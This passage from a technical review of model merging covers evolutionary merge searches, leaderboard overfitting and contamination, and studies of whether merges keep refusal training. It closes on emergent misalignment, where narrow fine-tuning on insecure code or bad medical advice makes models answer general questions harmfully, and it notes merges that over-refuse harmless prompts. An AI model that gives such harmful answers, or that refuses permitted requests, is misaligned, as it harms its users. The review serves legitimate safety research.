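The researchers also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, both by changing all its weights and by training a small LoRA adapter. They tried three learning rates and kept the best. The highest mathematics score was 43.2%, compared with 52.0% for the weight merge, and fine-tuning did more damage to other skills.

Language scores fell in five of the six fine-tuning experiments. The largest drop, 19 points, came when the researchers fine-tuned all of Abel's weights. The exception was the Japanese parent with a LoRA adapter, which gained 0.3 points in language but reached only 20.8% in mathematics.

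This comparison favours merging in one respect, because each fine-tuned model had a single parent while the merge combined three, including one whose ancestor was trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. A fairer test would fine-tune a merge of all three made without search. Still, fine-tuning had more ways to damage other behaviour, since it adjusted millions or billions of numbers and the search adjusted only six.

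#### Adding irrelevant parents

The researchers added models for German, Spanish, Chinese and other subjects unrelated to the task to test whether the search still worked with poorly chosen parents. The search reached 50.0% with no irrelevant parents, 46.8% with either one or two, 48.4% with four and 40.8% with eight.

The researchers describe the method as relatively robust, but accuracy should have returned to about 50% if the search had removed all eight irrelevant parents. The 9-point drop suggests that the search could not fully separate useful parents from useless ones, although noise may explain part of the drop. An unsafe parent that has little effect on the score could remain in the merge for the same reason.

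### Scoring merges on fewer questions

Evolutionary merging is slow when every candidate must answer every question. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 1,000 merges, each answering 1,000 questions, would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card. The paper's method has each candidate answer as few as 20 questions and predicts its answers to the rest.

The predictions come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It gives each model $m$ a list of abilities $\gamma_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$ and a list $\alpha_i$ of how much it depends on each ability. The probability of a correct answer is

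$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\gamma_m+\beta_i)} .$$

Mencattini and colleagues estimate the properties of the questions from published results of many other models. They have each parent answer the full set once and estimate its abilities from those answers. They then assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, so they only have to estimate a few weights from the merged model's answers to the small sample.

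For a question that depends on one ability, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a parent with ability 2 has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a parent with ability −1 has a 27% chance. If the merge inherits half of each parent's ability, it has ability 0.5 and a 62% chance.

The estimated score weights real and predicted answers by their number. If a merge answers 45 of 100 sampled questions correctly and the formula predicts 40% on the other 900, its estimated accuracy is $0.1 \times 45 + 0.9 \times 40 = 40.5\%$. A variant gives the real answers more weight. On six existing merged models, both versions gave more accurate estimates than the raw score on the sample.

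The researchers applied this to Japanese mathematics and compared the results with Sakana AI's weight merge, which they tested again under their own conditions.

| Search | Merges tried | Questions per merge | Time on one card | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12.3 hours | 38% |
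| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10.5 hours | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10.3 hours | 34% |

The savings are large, but so is the loss in accuracy. Going from 100 questions to 20 saves another 11 hours but lowers accuracy by 8 points. The theory of selection predicts this drop, since a noisier score is a worse measure of real ability. The gap between MERGE³ and the original search could also come from MERGE³ trying fewer merges and using one different mathematics parent.

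MERGE³ worked better when the researchers combined models for four languages. With only 20 questions per language, the merge scored between 4 and 19 points higher than each language's own model on science questions. As a check, they merged an Italian model with itself using the same procedure, and its mathematics score fell. The earlier gains therefore came from combining different models, not just from adapting to the style of the questions.

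The assumption about abilities would be risky in a safety test. If two parents both refuse harmful requests but a merge halfway between them rarely does, the formula would still tend to predict refusals for every request the merge was not tested on. With a sample of 2%, the observed failures would have little effect on the estimate. The researchers justify the assumption only for merges that improve on their parents.

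They also released Mergenetic, a software library that combines MergeKit's merging methods with 19 search algorithms, including CMA-ES. Users choose the parents, the merging method and the fitness function. Some algorithms can optimize several scores at once, so a user could add a refusal test without writing a new search method.

### Better search methods in 2026

Two 2026 studies present methods intended to find good merges with fewer evaluations than CMA-ES or random search. One uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For untested settings, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then chooses the settings that seem most likely to bring an improvement, either because the predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

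Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, applied this to several skills at once. They looked for the Pareto front, the set of merges that no other merge beats on one skill without doing worse on another, rather than a single best merge. They measured the quality of a front by its hypervolume, which for two skills is the area it covers above a chosen minimum.

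Suppose the minimum is 30% in instruction following and 50% in mathematics. A merge with scores of 50% and 80% covers an area of $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. A second merge that scores 60% on both covers $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$. Of that, 0.02 overlaps with the first, so together they cover 0.07.

The researchers merged versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without an extra parent model chosen for coding. They used 30% of each benchmark for the search and the rest for testing, and repeated every search ten times. Bayesian optimisation beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons on the test questions. The table shows the hypervolumes for four of these comparisons. Hypervolumes can be compared only within a row.

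| Parents and merging method | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two parents, linear average | 0.0659 | 0.0664 |
| Qwen, two parents, TIES | 0.0847 | 0.0739 |
| Llama, two parents, TIES | 0.1145 | 0.0764 |
| Llama, three parents, four blocks of layers | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

With a single mixing weight, 100 random tries already cover the whole range, so a more sophisticated search can improve little on random search. The advantage of Bayesian search grew when there were four to eight settings. Part of that advantage may come from starting with 4 to 18 additional merges and with settings that reproduced the parent models.

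A Pareto front is useful for safety because it shows how much of one score a developer must give up to improve another. In one Qwen search, some merges beat both parents on both skills. In one Llama search, no single merge matched the better parent on each skill, so a developer would have had to choose between instruction following and mathematics. If refusal were one of the scores, the same method would show whether a safer merge had to be worse at something else.

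#### Learning to propose merges

*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces CMA-ES's random sampling with a small neural network. It divides all the merges tried so far into winners (the top 30%) and losers. The network learns to turn a loser's settings into something closer to a winner's, and a second network learns the reverse, which keeps the changes from becoming arbitrary. The search then applies the first network to its current candidates to propose new ones.

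After each round, the best merges replace the original parents. This lets the search weight the original parents' changes more extremely than it could with a fixed set of parents, but it adds no new changes, because every later model is still a weighted sum of the original ones.

The researchers merged ten versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. They searched separately for each of eight tests and reported both the validation score that guided the search and the score on fresh questions, so readers can measure overfitting directly. The table gives gains over the unmerged base model in percentage points.

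| Test | CMA-ES, validation | CMA-ES, fresh | EvoGM, validation | EvoGM, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.5 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 11.5 | 1.0 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 17.5 | 18.8 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| NLGraph (graph problems) | 14.5 | 16.1 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
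| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 7.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| AbstainQA (declining to guess) | −1.5 | −2.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| **Mean** | **6.9** | **5.7** | **11.8** | **9.3** |

The search found large improvements in mathematics and graph problems with little overfitting, since the gains on fresh questions were about as large as those on validation questions. On MMLU-Pro, however, CMA-ES gained 11.5 points on validation questions but only 1.0 on fresh ones. Jiang and colleagues say they normally used 200 validation questions, but the MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of one seventieth, which suggests a set of 70. If so, the 11.5-point gain amounts to eight questions.

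The means understate the overfitting because the base model happened to do much better on the validation questions in Knowledge Crosswords than on the fresh ones. Excluding Knowledge Crosswords, CMA-ES kept about two-thirds of its average gain and EvoGM about 70%.

The researchers count TruthfulQA and AbstainQA as safety-related tests, although neither measures refusal of harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, most of the gain disappeared on new questions. On AbstainQA, CMA-ES ended below the base model even though it selected for that score. Adding a safety-related test to the fitness function may therefore achieve little if the validation set is small or the parent models have little to contribute.

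The researchers also looked for one merge that did well on all eight tests. They report an average of 38.0% for EvoGM and 37.5% for CMA-ES, but these figures mix validation scores with scores on fresh questions. On the fresh questions alone, EvoGM averages 35.5%, CMA-ES 34.9%, task arithmetic without search 34.7% and the base model 32.7%. Search was very useful for finding specialists, but it added less than a point over task arithmetic when one model had to handle all eight tests.

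The same ranking held in two larger experiments. EvoGM had the highest average of the methods compared, 60.3%, when merging ten versions of Qwen3-8B, and it beat CMA-ES by about one point when merging 20 image models. When the researchers repeated the single-test searches four times, EvoGM's average lead over two other search methods was statistically significant.

### Keeping a diverse population

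CMA-ES gradually concentrates on one region of settings and can lose models that are weaker overall but good at something unusual. Sakana AI's later methods are designed to keep such models. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) started with three versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned for programming, one for operating-system tasks and one for database queries.

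CycleQD sorts merged models into a grid according to two of the skills, with 15 levels for each. Every cell keeps only the model that is best at the remaining skill. A model that is mediocre at databases can therefore survive if no other model has the same combination of programming and operating-system levels. The search uses three such grids, each keeping the best models at a different skill, and switches between them every generation.

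To make a new candidate, CycleQD picks two models from a grid, favouring those that do well on all three skills, and merges them. Merging alone can produce only weighted sums of the original parents' changes from the base model, so CycleQD then breaks the new model's changes into their main components and randomly strengthens or weakens each one. The researchers found that unrestricted random changes led to overfitting.

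After 1,200 generations, they combined the best model from each grid into one. It averaged about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the three skills and kept its performance on general language benchmarks. For safety, the grids may be more useful than the final model. They can hold hundreds of capable models, so a developer could run a refusal test on all of them and choose a safe one. Those tests would not cover the final merge, because it is a new model.

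*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced M2N2, which maintains diversity through competition instead of a grid. The models that answer a question correctly share a fixed number of points, usually one. In a population of 20, each model gets 0.05 points for a question they all answer correctly, but a model gets the full point if it is the only one to answer correctly, so rare skills protect it from removal.

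After picking one parent, the method favours partners that correctly answer questions the first one gets wrong, especially questions few other models can answer. It then splits the list of weights at a random point and mixes the parents in different proportions on each side. Repeated merging adds more split points, so developers don't have to decide in advance which layers to mix separately.

Abrantes and colleagues first tested M2N2 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Starting from random weights, it matched CMA-ES with much less computation. Ten runs took about one hour instead of 15. An ordinary genetic algorithm with merging improved quickly at first, but its models soon became too similar and it settled on a worse solution. When the researchers started from two trained networks, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, the random boundaries became crucial.

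They then applied the method to language and image models and report that it preserved important abilities that the fitness function did not measure. But the competition itself protects only skills that earn points. If no question in the set involves a harmful request, the last model that refuses such requests gets no advantage from doing so.

### Merged models on public leaderboards

The largest search over merges was an uncoordinated one by users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their scores on public benchmarks. The leaderboard was run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users merged highly ranked models, submitted the results and merged the best of those again. By 2024, according to Akiba and colleagues, merged models dominated the top of the leaderboard. Mencattini and colleagues report that merged models made up around 30% of all listed models in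 early 2025.

The true share may have been higher. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained to the organisers about models that their creators had submitted as unmerged, even though the models' own descriptions called them merges. Few of these models came from an evolutionary algorithm. Mencattini and colleagues found no evolved merges on public leaderboards and suspect this was because the search takes so much computation.

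Automerger, an experiment by the developer Maxime Labonne, automatically picked two random models from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them using SLERP or DARE-TIES. If the merged model scored well enough, it entered the top 20 and could be picked for later merges. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models that overfit the leaderboard's benchmarks. They noted that Labonne's main aim was to collect data on merging rather than to make better models.

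One of these random merges ranked first among models with seven billion weights. *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard* describes it as a simple SLERP merge of two top models, one of which Automerger had also made. On another leaderboard, the same model ranked only ninth among Automerger's merges.

That drop would be expected if luck or overfitting had helped the model reach first place, but it is weak evidence. Scores on the second leaderboard were so close that a small difference could move a model several places. The two leaderboards also weren't fully independent. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* lists TruthfulQA among the second leaderboard's tests, and the Open LLM Leaderboard used it too.

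Contamination is a more serious problem than luck. A model is contaminated if it has trained on the test questions, so its score partly reflects memory. In a discussion among leaderboard users, *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, one participant blamed contamination on merging models that were already merges, though this is an opinion rather than a measurement. Merging cannot by itself add test questions, but it can pass on what a contaminated parent has memorised, and selection by leaderboard score favours such parents. After several rounds of merging, it may also be hard to tell which ancestor was contaminated.

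Scoring the merges and their ancestors on newly written questions of the same difficulty would show how much of their advantage came from memorization. The same participant suggested keeping the leaderboard's questions private. That would stop developers from training on the questions, but they could still overfit to them through selection, because people would still use the scores to choose which models to merge next.

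## Tests of whether merged models keep their parents' safety training

The studies below test models that were merged by a fixed recipe and have at least one safety-trained parent. Unlike the searches above, these merges involve little or no selection, so any changes in refusals mainly reflect the effect of merging itself. Some studies found that safety collapsed, and others used merging to restore it.

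### Mixing a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Instruction tuning, here meaning post-training, tends to make a model overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* describes an attempt to correct this by merging instruction-tuned models with their own base models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions, the average gap between Gemma-3-12B's confidence and its accuracy was 2 percentage points before instruction tuning and 53 after. A merged model with 40% of the weight on the instruction-tuned parent had a gap of 22 points and answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, more than either parent.

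The researchers then ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, on merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and higher scores are safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

| Share of instruction-tuned parent | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
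| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing in 10% base weights cut Gemma's ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2. A change proportional to the weights would have left it at 82.1. Other abilities were much less sensitive. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length, a merge with the same proportions scored 76.2%, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned parent. A developer who chose the mixing weight by MMLU-Pro accuracy would have picked the 40% merge and lost the whole improvement on ToxiGen without noticing.

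Hazardous knowledge changed little, probably because safety training mostly affects willingness to answer. Still, 15 of the 18 merges scored higher on WMDP than both their parents. Seven of the nine Gemma merges also beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, so merging may have made most of them better at answering knowledge questions, including dangerous ones.

#### Is the base model a safety floor?

The researchers argue that the base model is a "safety floor", meaning that any merge of the two is at least as safe as the base model. Because the base model is already public, they conclude that merging adds no new risk. Their results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen merges scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. These differences are small, and the nine scores are not independent evidence because the merges resemble each other. But a merge can be worse than both of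 its parents, as the example with two minima showed.

A base model is also harder to misuse in one respect, because it follows instructions poorly. Gemma's base model scored 19.4% on IFEval, while the merge with 90% instruction-tuned weights scored 76.2%. A merge that follows instructions well but has lost much of its safety training could be more useful than either parent to someone with a harmful request.

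The argument also concerns only what malicious users can already obtain. If a company replaces an instruction-tuned model with a merge, its ordinary users lose the protection of any safety training the merge has lost, even though the base model was already public.

Moving further in the direction of instruction tuning does not reliably fix the problem. Song and Zheng cite work in which extrapolating past an aligned model improved its alignment. But when the Gemma researchers enlarged the instruction-tuning change by 10%, the model scored 75.4% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and when they doubled the change, the score fell to 10.3%.

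### One parent that refuses and one that grades harm

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether a merge can keep two safety skills. They started with two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. They fine-tuned one on about 9,000 medical prompts to grade the harmfulness of requests on a four-level scale, and the other on about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

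The researchers used four methods to merge the two models with equal weights. They then retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, to match the grading parent, and repeated the merges. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Correct grades, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | | |
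| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

With the full data, every merged model kept most of its refusals but lost almost all of its ability to grade. The DARE-TIES merge looks best on refusal rate alone, but it also refused more than a quarter of harmless prompts and could hardly grade.

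The merges may still recognise harm despite their low grading scores. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, but the original model scored 0.3%, so it probably didn't give its answers in the required form. A merge that refuses a prompt instead of grading it also scores zero on that prompt, even if it recognises the harm.

#### The size of the task vectors

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the task vectors. In each layer, the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading parent's. The two vectors were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.011), not pointing in opposite directions.

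A linear average keeps half of each task vector, so the difference in size does not by itself favour refusal. The skills differ in how much the other parent's changes disturb them. Suppose the refusal vector has length 4 and the grading vector has length 1. The average then contains a refusal change of length 2 and a grading change of length 0.5. The unrelated refusal change is four times as large as the grading change, so it disturbs grading more than the grading change disturbs refusal.

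TIES favours the larger vector more directly, because it keeps the sign of the larger change when the two parents' changes to a weight have opposite signs. It kept the refusing parent's sign in 73.5% of these conflicts. SLERP gave nearly the same results as linear averaging because the two models' weights were so close to parallel that MergeKit's implementation switched to a linear average.

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that each skill depends on. Attention heads are the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it uses when processing the current one. Grading depended on 76 of the model's 104 heads. The merges still relied on 49% to 65% of those heads, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. A head can therefore remain important in a merged model without serving the same function.

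#### What the matched-data experiment shows

With matched data, grading did not recover under linear averaging, SLERP or TIES, so the larger training set was not the only cause of the collapse. Under DARE-TIES, grading rose to 20.0%, still below chance, while refusals fell to 29.2%.

Choudhary and colleagues overstate the experiment's result when they treat it as causal support for their explanation based on size. Using less data reduced the share of weights with large changes from 0.10% to 0.002%, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it also made the refusing parent weaker, at 77.0% instead of 88.0%. Although the gap in size shrank, grading got slightly worse under three of the four methods.

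They propose rescaling the two task vectors to the same length before merging as a better test. Adding half of the grading vector to the original model, without the refusing parent, would be another useful control. If that model also failed to grade, the cause would be dilution of the grading vector rather than interference from refusal. The study covers only one small model, one pair of skills and equal weights, so other merges could behave differently.

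### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its original

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried to reverse this by averaging the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. The method needs no safety data and no further training.

They fine-tuned three models for reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use, with three random seeds for each combination of model and task. For each merge, they tried nine mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on validation data. A classifier then judged the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests. Before fine-tuning, the percentages were 1.2% for Llama-3-8B, 0% for Gemma-2-2B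 and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, averaged | Gemma, fine-tuned | Gemma, averaged | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Programming | 11.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Averaging reduced harmful answers in 10 of the 12 cases. The mean rate fell from 10.1% to 5.2%, compared with 3.4% for the original models, so averaging reversed about three-quarters of the increase. More than half of the total reduction came from one case, Llama fine-tuned for medical advice. Task scores also rose in 9 of the 12 cases, which gives even developers who care only about the task a reason to use the method.

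The search was small, choosing among only nine mixing weights, and its score did not include safety. Leaving safety out did no harm in most cases, but for the Llama medical model, SLERP beat linear averaging on the task by 0.5789 to 0.5738 while giving harmful answers to 24.3% of the requests, compared with 4.1% for linear averaging. The two methods should give almost identical models at the same mixing weight, so the search probably chose a larger share of the fine-tuned model for SLERP, which would explain both the slightly higher task score and the much higher rate of harmful answers.

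### Merging only some of the layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeMERGE* that averaging whole models discards too much of what they learned in fine-tuning. Their three-step method changes only the layers in which fine-tuning appears to have moved away from the safety training.

First, it subtracts the base model's weights in each layer from those of the instruction-tuned model. The difference, $V$, represents safety training, although it also includes everything else that instruction tuning changed. From it, the method builds the matrix

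$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the size of $V$. Multiplying a change by $C$ keeps mainly the part that lies along the directions in which instruction tuning moved the layer.

Next, it compares the fine-tuning change $\Delta W_f$ with the result of that multiplication:

$$\rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f).$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the method treats the layer as unsafe. It then mixes in the same layer's change $\Delta W_s$ from a model trained on safety examples:

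$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s .$$

Suppose a layer has only two weights and instruction tuning changed only the first, so $V = (1, 0)$. Multiplying a fine-tuning change of (3, 4) by $C$ gives (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the method merges this layer because the cosine is below it. If the safety-trained model's change is (5, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the merged change is (3.4, 3.2). Its cosine, computed the same way, is 0.73, which is above the threshold.

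In the same example, a fine-tuning change of (−5, 0) directly reverses the safety training, but multiplication leaves it unchanged, so its cosine is 1 and the method doesn't change the layer. The cosine shows whether a change falls outside the directions of $V$, but not whether a change inside them strengthens safety or undoes it. This may matter little after ordinary fine-tuning, but it could matter when the data push directly against refusals.

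#### Results

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on school mathematics and on biomedical questions. Each cell below gives the accuracy in mathematics, followed by the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm test that the model answered unsafely. "Safety data" means adding 2,500 safety examples to the fine-tuning set, with no merging.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety data | Whole-model average | SafeMERGE |
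|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE merged 28 to 34 layer updates, roughly half of the total. This kept nearly all of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning, or improved on it, and made three of the four models safer than their originals.

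The comparison with whole-model averaging is not quite fair because SafeMERGE merges with a parent that has had extra safety training, whereas the averaging method uses the original model. For Llama-3.1, the extra training had already cut that parent's unsafe answers from 11.3% to 6.3%, so some of SafeMERGE's safety advantage must come from the better parent. Choosing which layers to merge mainly protects accuracy. As the researchers raised the threshold and merged more layers, safety improved but mathematics scores fell.

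The two studies also chose mixing weights differently. Djuhera and colleagues used a single weight of 0.5 for the whole-model average, while Farn and colleagues picked the best weight for each task. This may explain why averaging lowered Qwen-2.5's mathematics accuracy by more than 11 points in the first study but usually improved task scores in the second.

Djuhera and colleagues chose their safety-trained parent from four candidates using DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, the same tests they used to report results, which could make SafeMERGE look slightly better than it is. But there were only four candidates, and unsafe answers fell by 12 to 20 points in mathematics, so the winner's curse can't explain most of the improvement. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data also worked well, and is simpler for developers who still control the training.

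### Merging compared with mixing data

Developers who want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless can train it on data for all three aims at once, or train separate models and merge them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* compares these approaches using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained five copies of each model on different preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with the better one marked. They merged each set of five using 13 methods and compared the results with models trained on data mixed in three ways.

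The researchers measure harmlessness by averaging scores on two tests. Salad-Bench measures the share of answers that are safe, while OR-Bench tests for excessive refusal, and models that refuse less score higher. The table shows the best method of each type by their overall score.

| Model | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3, best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 73.2 |
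| Llama-3, best merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral, original | 78.1 | 74.7 | 76.4 |
| Mistral, best data mixture | 81.9 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, best merge | 84.3 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

On Llama-3, the best merge gained 20 points in harmlessness entirely because it made fewer unwarranted refusals, while its share of safe answers fell slightly. That may still be a good trade-off for users, but it isn't evidence that merging made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. On Mistral, the share of safe answers and the score for avoiding unwarranted refusals both rose.

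The researchers conclude that merging is better than mixing data. Their overall score averages the percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On Llama-3, the best merge gained 15.0% and the best mixture 10.2%. But they tested 13 merging methods and only three mixtures, so comparing the best of each favours merging. On average, merging did little better than mixing, with gains of 7.9% and 7.2% on Llama-3 and about 1% for both on Mistral.

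None of the merges seriously damaged safety. Across the 13 methods, Salad-Bench scores ranged from 88.0 to 92.2 on Llama-3, close to the original model's 91.2, and every Mistral merge scored higher than the original Mistral model.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference depends on which parents share the safety training. Let $s$ be the change that instruction tuning made to the base weights, including safety training, and let $t$ be the change from later fine-tuning. Merging an instruction-tuned model with its base gives

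$$\lambda(\theta_{\text{base}}+s) + (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda s ,$$

which dilutes the safety training. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its safety-trained original gives

$$\lambda(\theta_{\text{base}}+s+t) + (1-\lambda)(\theta_{\text{base}}+s) = \theta_{\text{base}} + s + \lambda t .$$

Here the merge keeps all of $s$ and dilutes only the fine-tuning, including any damage the fine-tuning did to refusals. The same holds when several parents descend from one safety-trained model and their merging weights add up to one, as in a plain average of the helpful, honest and harmless models. Merging does not give this protection if a parent's own fine-tuning strongly opposes $s$. Choudhary and colleagues cite experiments by Hammoud and colleagues (2024) in which one misaligned parent compromised the safety of a merge.

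The equations describe weights, and behaviour need not change in proportion to them. Gemma lost about two-thirds of its ToxiGen improvement when the merge removed a tenth of $s$. Llama's medical model recovered most of its safety even though the merge kept part of $t$.

Refusal can also survive when only one parent has learned it, provided the training was extensive. The linear average kept 92% of the refusing Gemma parent's refusal rate when that parent had been trained on 262,000 examples, and 76% when it had been trained on 9,000. This could help explain why the greedy soups and plain averages in the earlier studies of expert models lost most of their refusals, if the safety expert had changed little compared with the other experts.

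However, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, because the new task may require large changes. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by the distance between weights instead of the cosine, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell from 78.5% to 42.1%, and unsafe answers rose from 8.8% to 17.4%.

The merging method also affects the results, but not consistently. TIES preserved the small Gemma model's refusals but destroyed its ability to grade. When used within SafeMERGE, TIES returned most models almost to their original behaviour, so they lost both the extra safety and most of what fine-tuning had taught them. Qwen-2.5 scored 56.7% in mathematics with TIES and 78.4% with linear merging. Linear merging is the most predictable of these methods, but its results still depend heavily on the mixing weight.

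The result also depends on the test. A base-model merge looks stable on WMDP but badly damaged on ToxiGen. Song and Zheng recommend combining several kinds of test, including adversarial ones, and checking whether safety is consistent across levels of capability. Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. Direct requests can make a model look safer than it is. The original Llama-3 model gave harmful answers to about 1% of the direct requests in HEx-PHI, whereas the much smaller Gemma model in the grading study failed to refuse 71% of jailbreaks even before merging.

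## Tests of how misalignment passes from parents to merged models

Merging can weaken a parent's faults as well as its safety training. How much of a fault remains depends on whether the other parents share it. The most detailed evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly more broadly.

### A narrow fault and a broad one

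Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025, when language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a training example in which a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements will affect their eligibility to donate blood. The model learns to reply, wrongly, that both disqualify the user immediately. After training on many such answers, it may also respond harmfully to people who say they are bored or want to make money quickly.

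Such a model is useful for studying merging because researchers can measure two faults separately. It gives bad medical advice, a narrow fault it learned directly from its training data, and it also gives harmful answers to general questions, a broad fault that nobody trained for.

Refusal tests may miss emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on Qwen2.5-14B but saw no strong sign of it on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark. They concluded that it mainly changes answers to harmless questions.

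The effect also depends on superficial features of the training data. Rao and colleagues found that a little training on safe financial advice corrected a misaligned model and seemed to make it resistant to further bad advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. When Li and colleagues changed the format of training data but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

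### When both parents are misaligned

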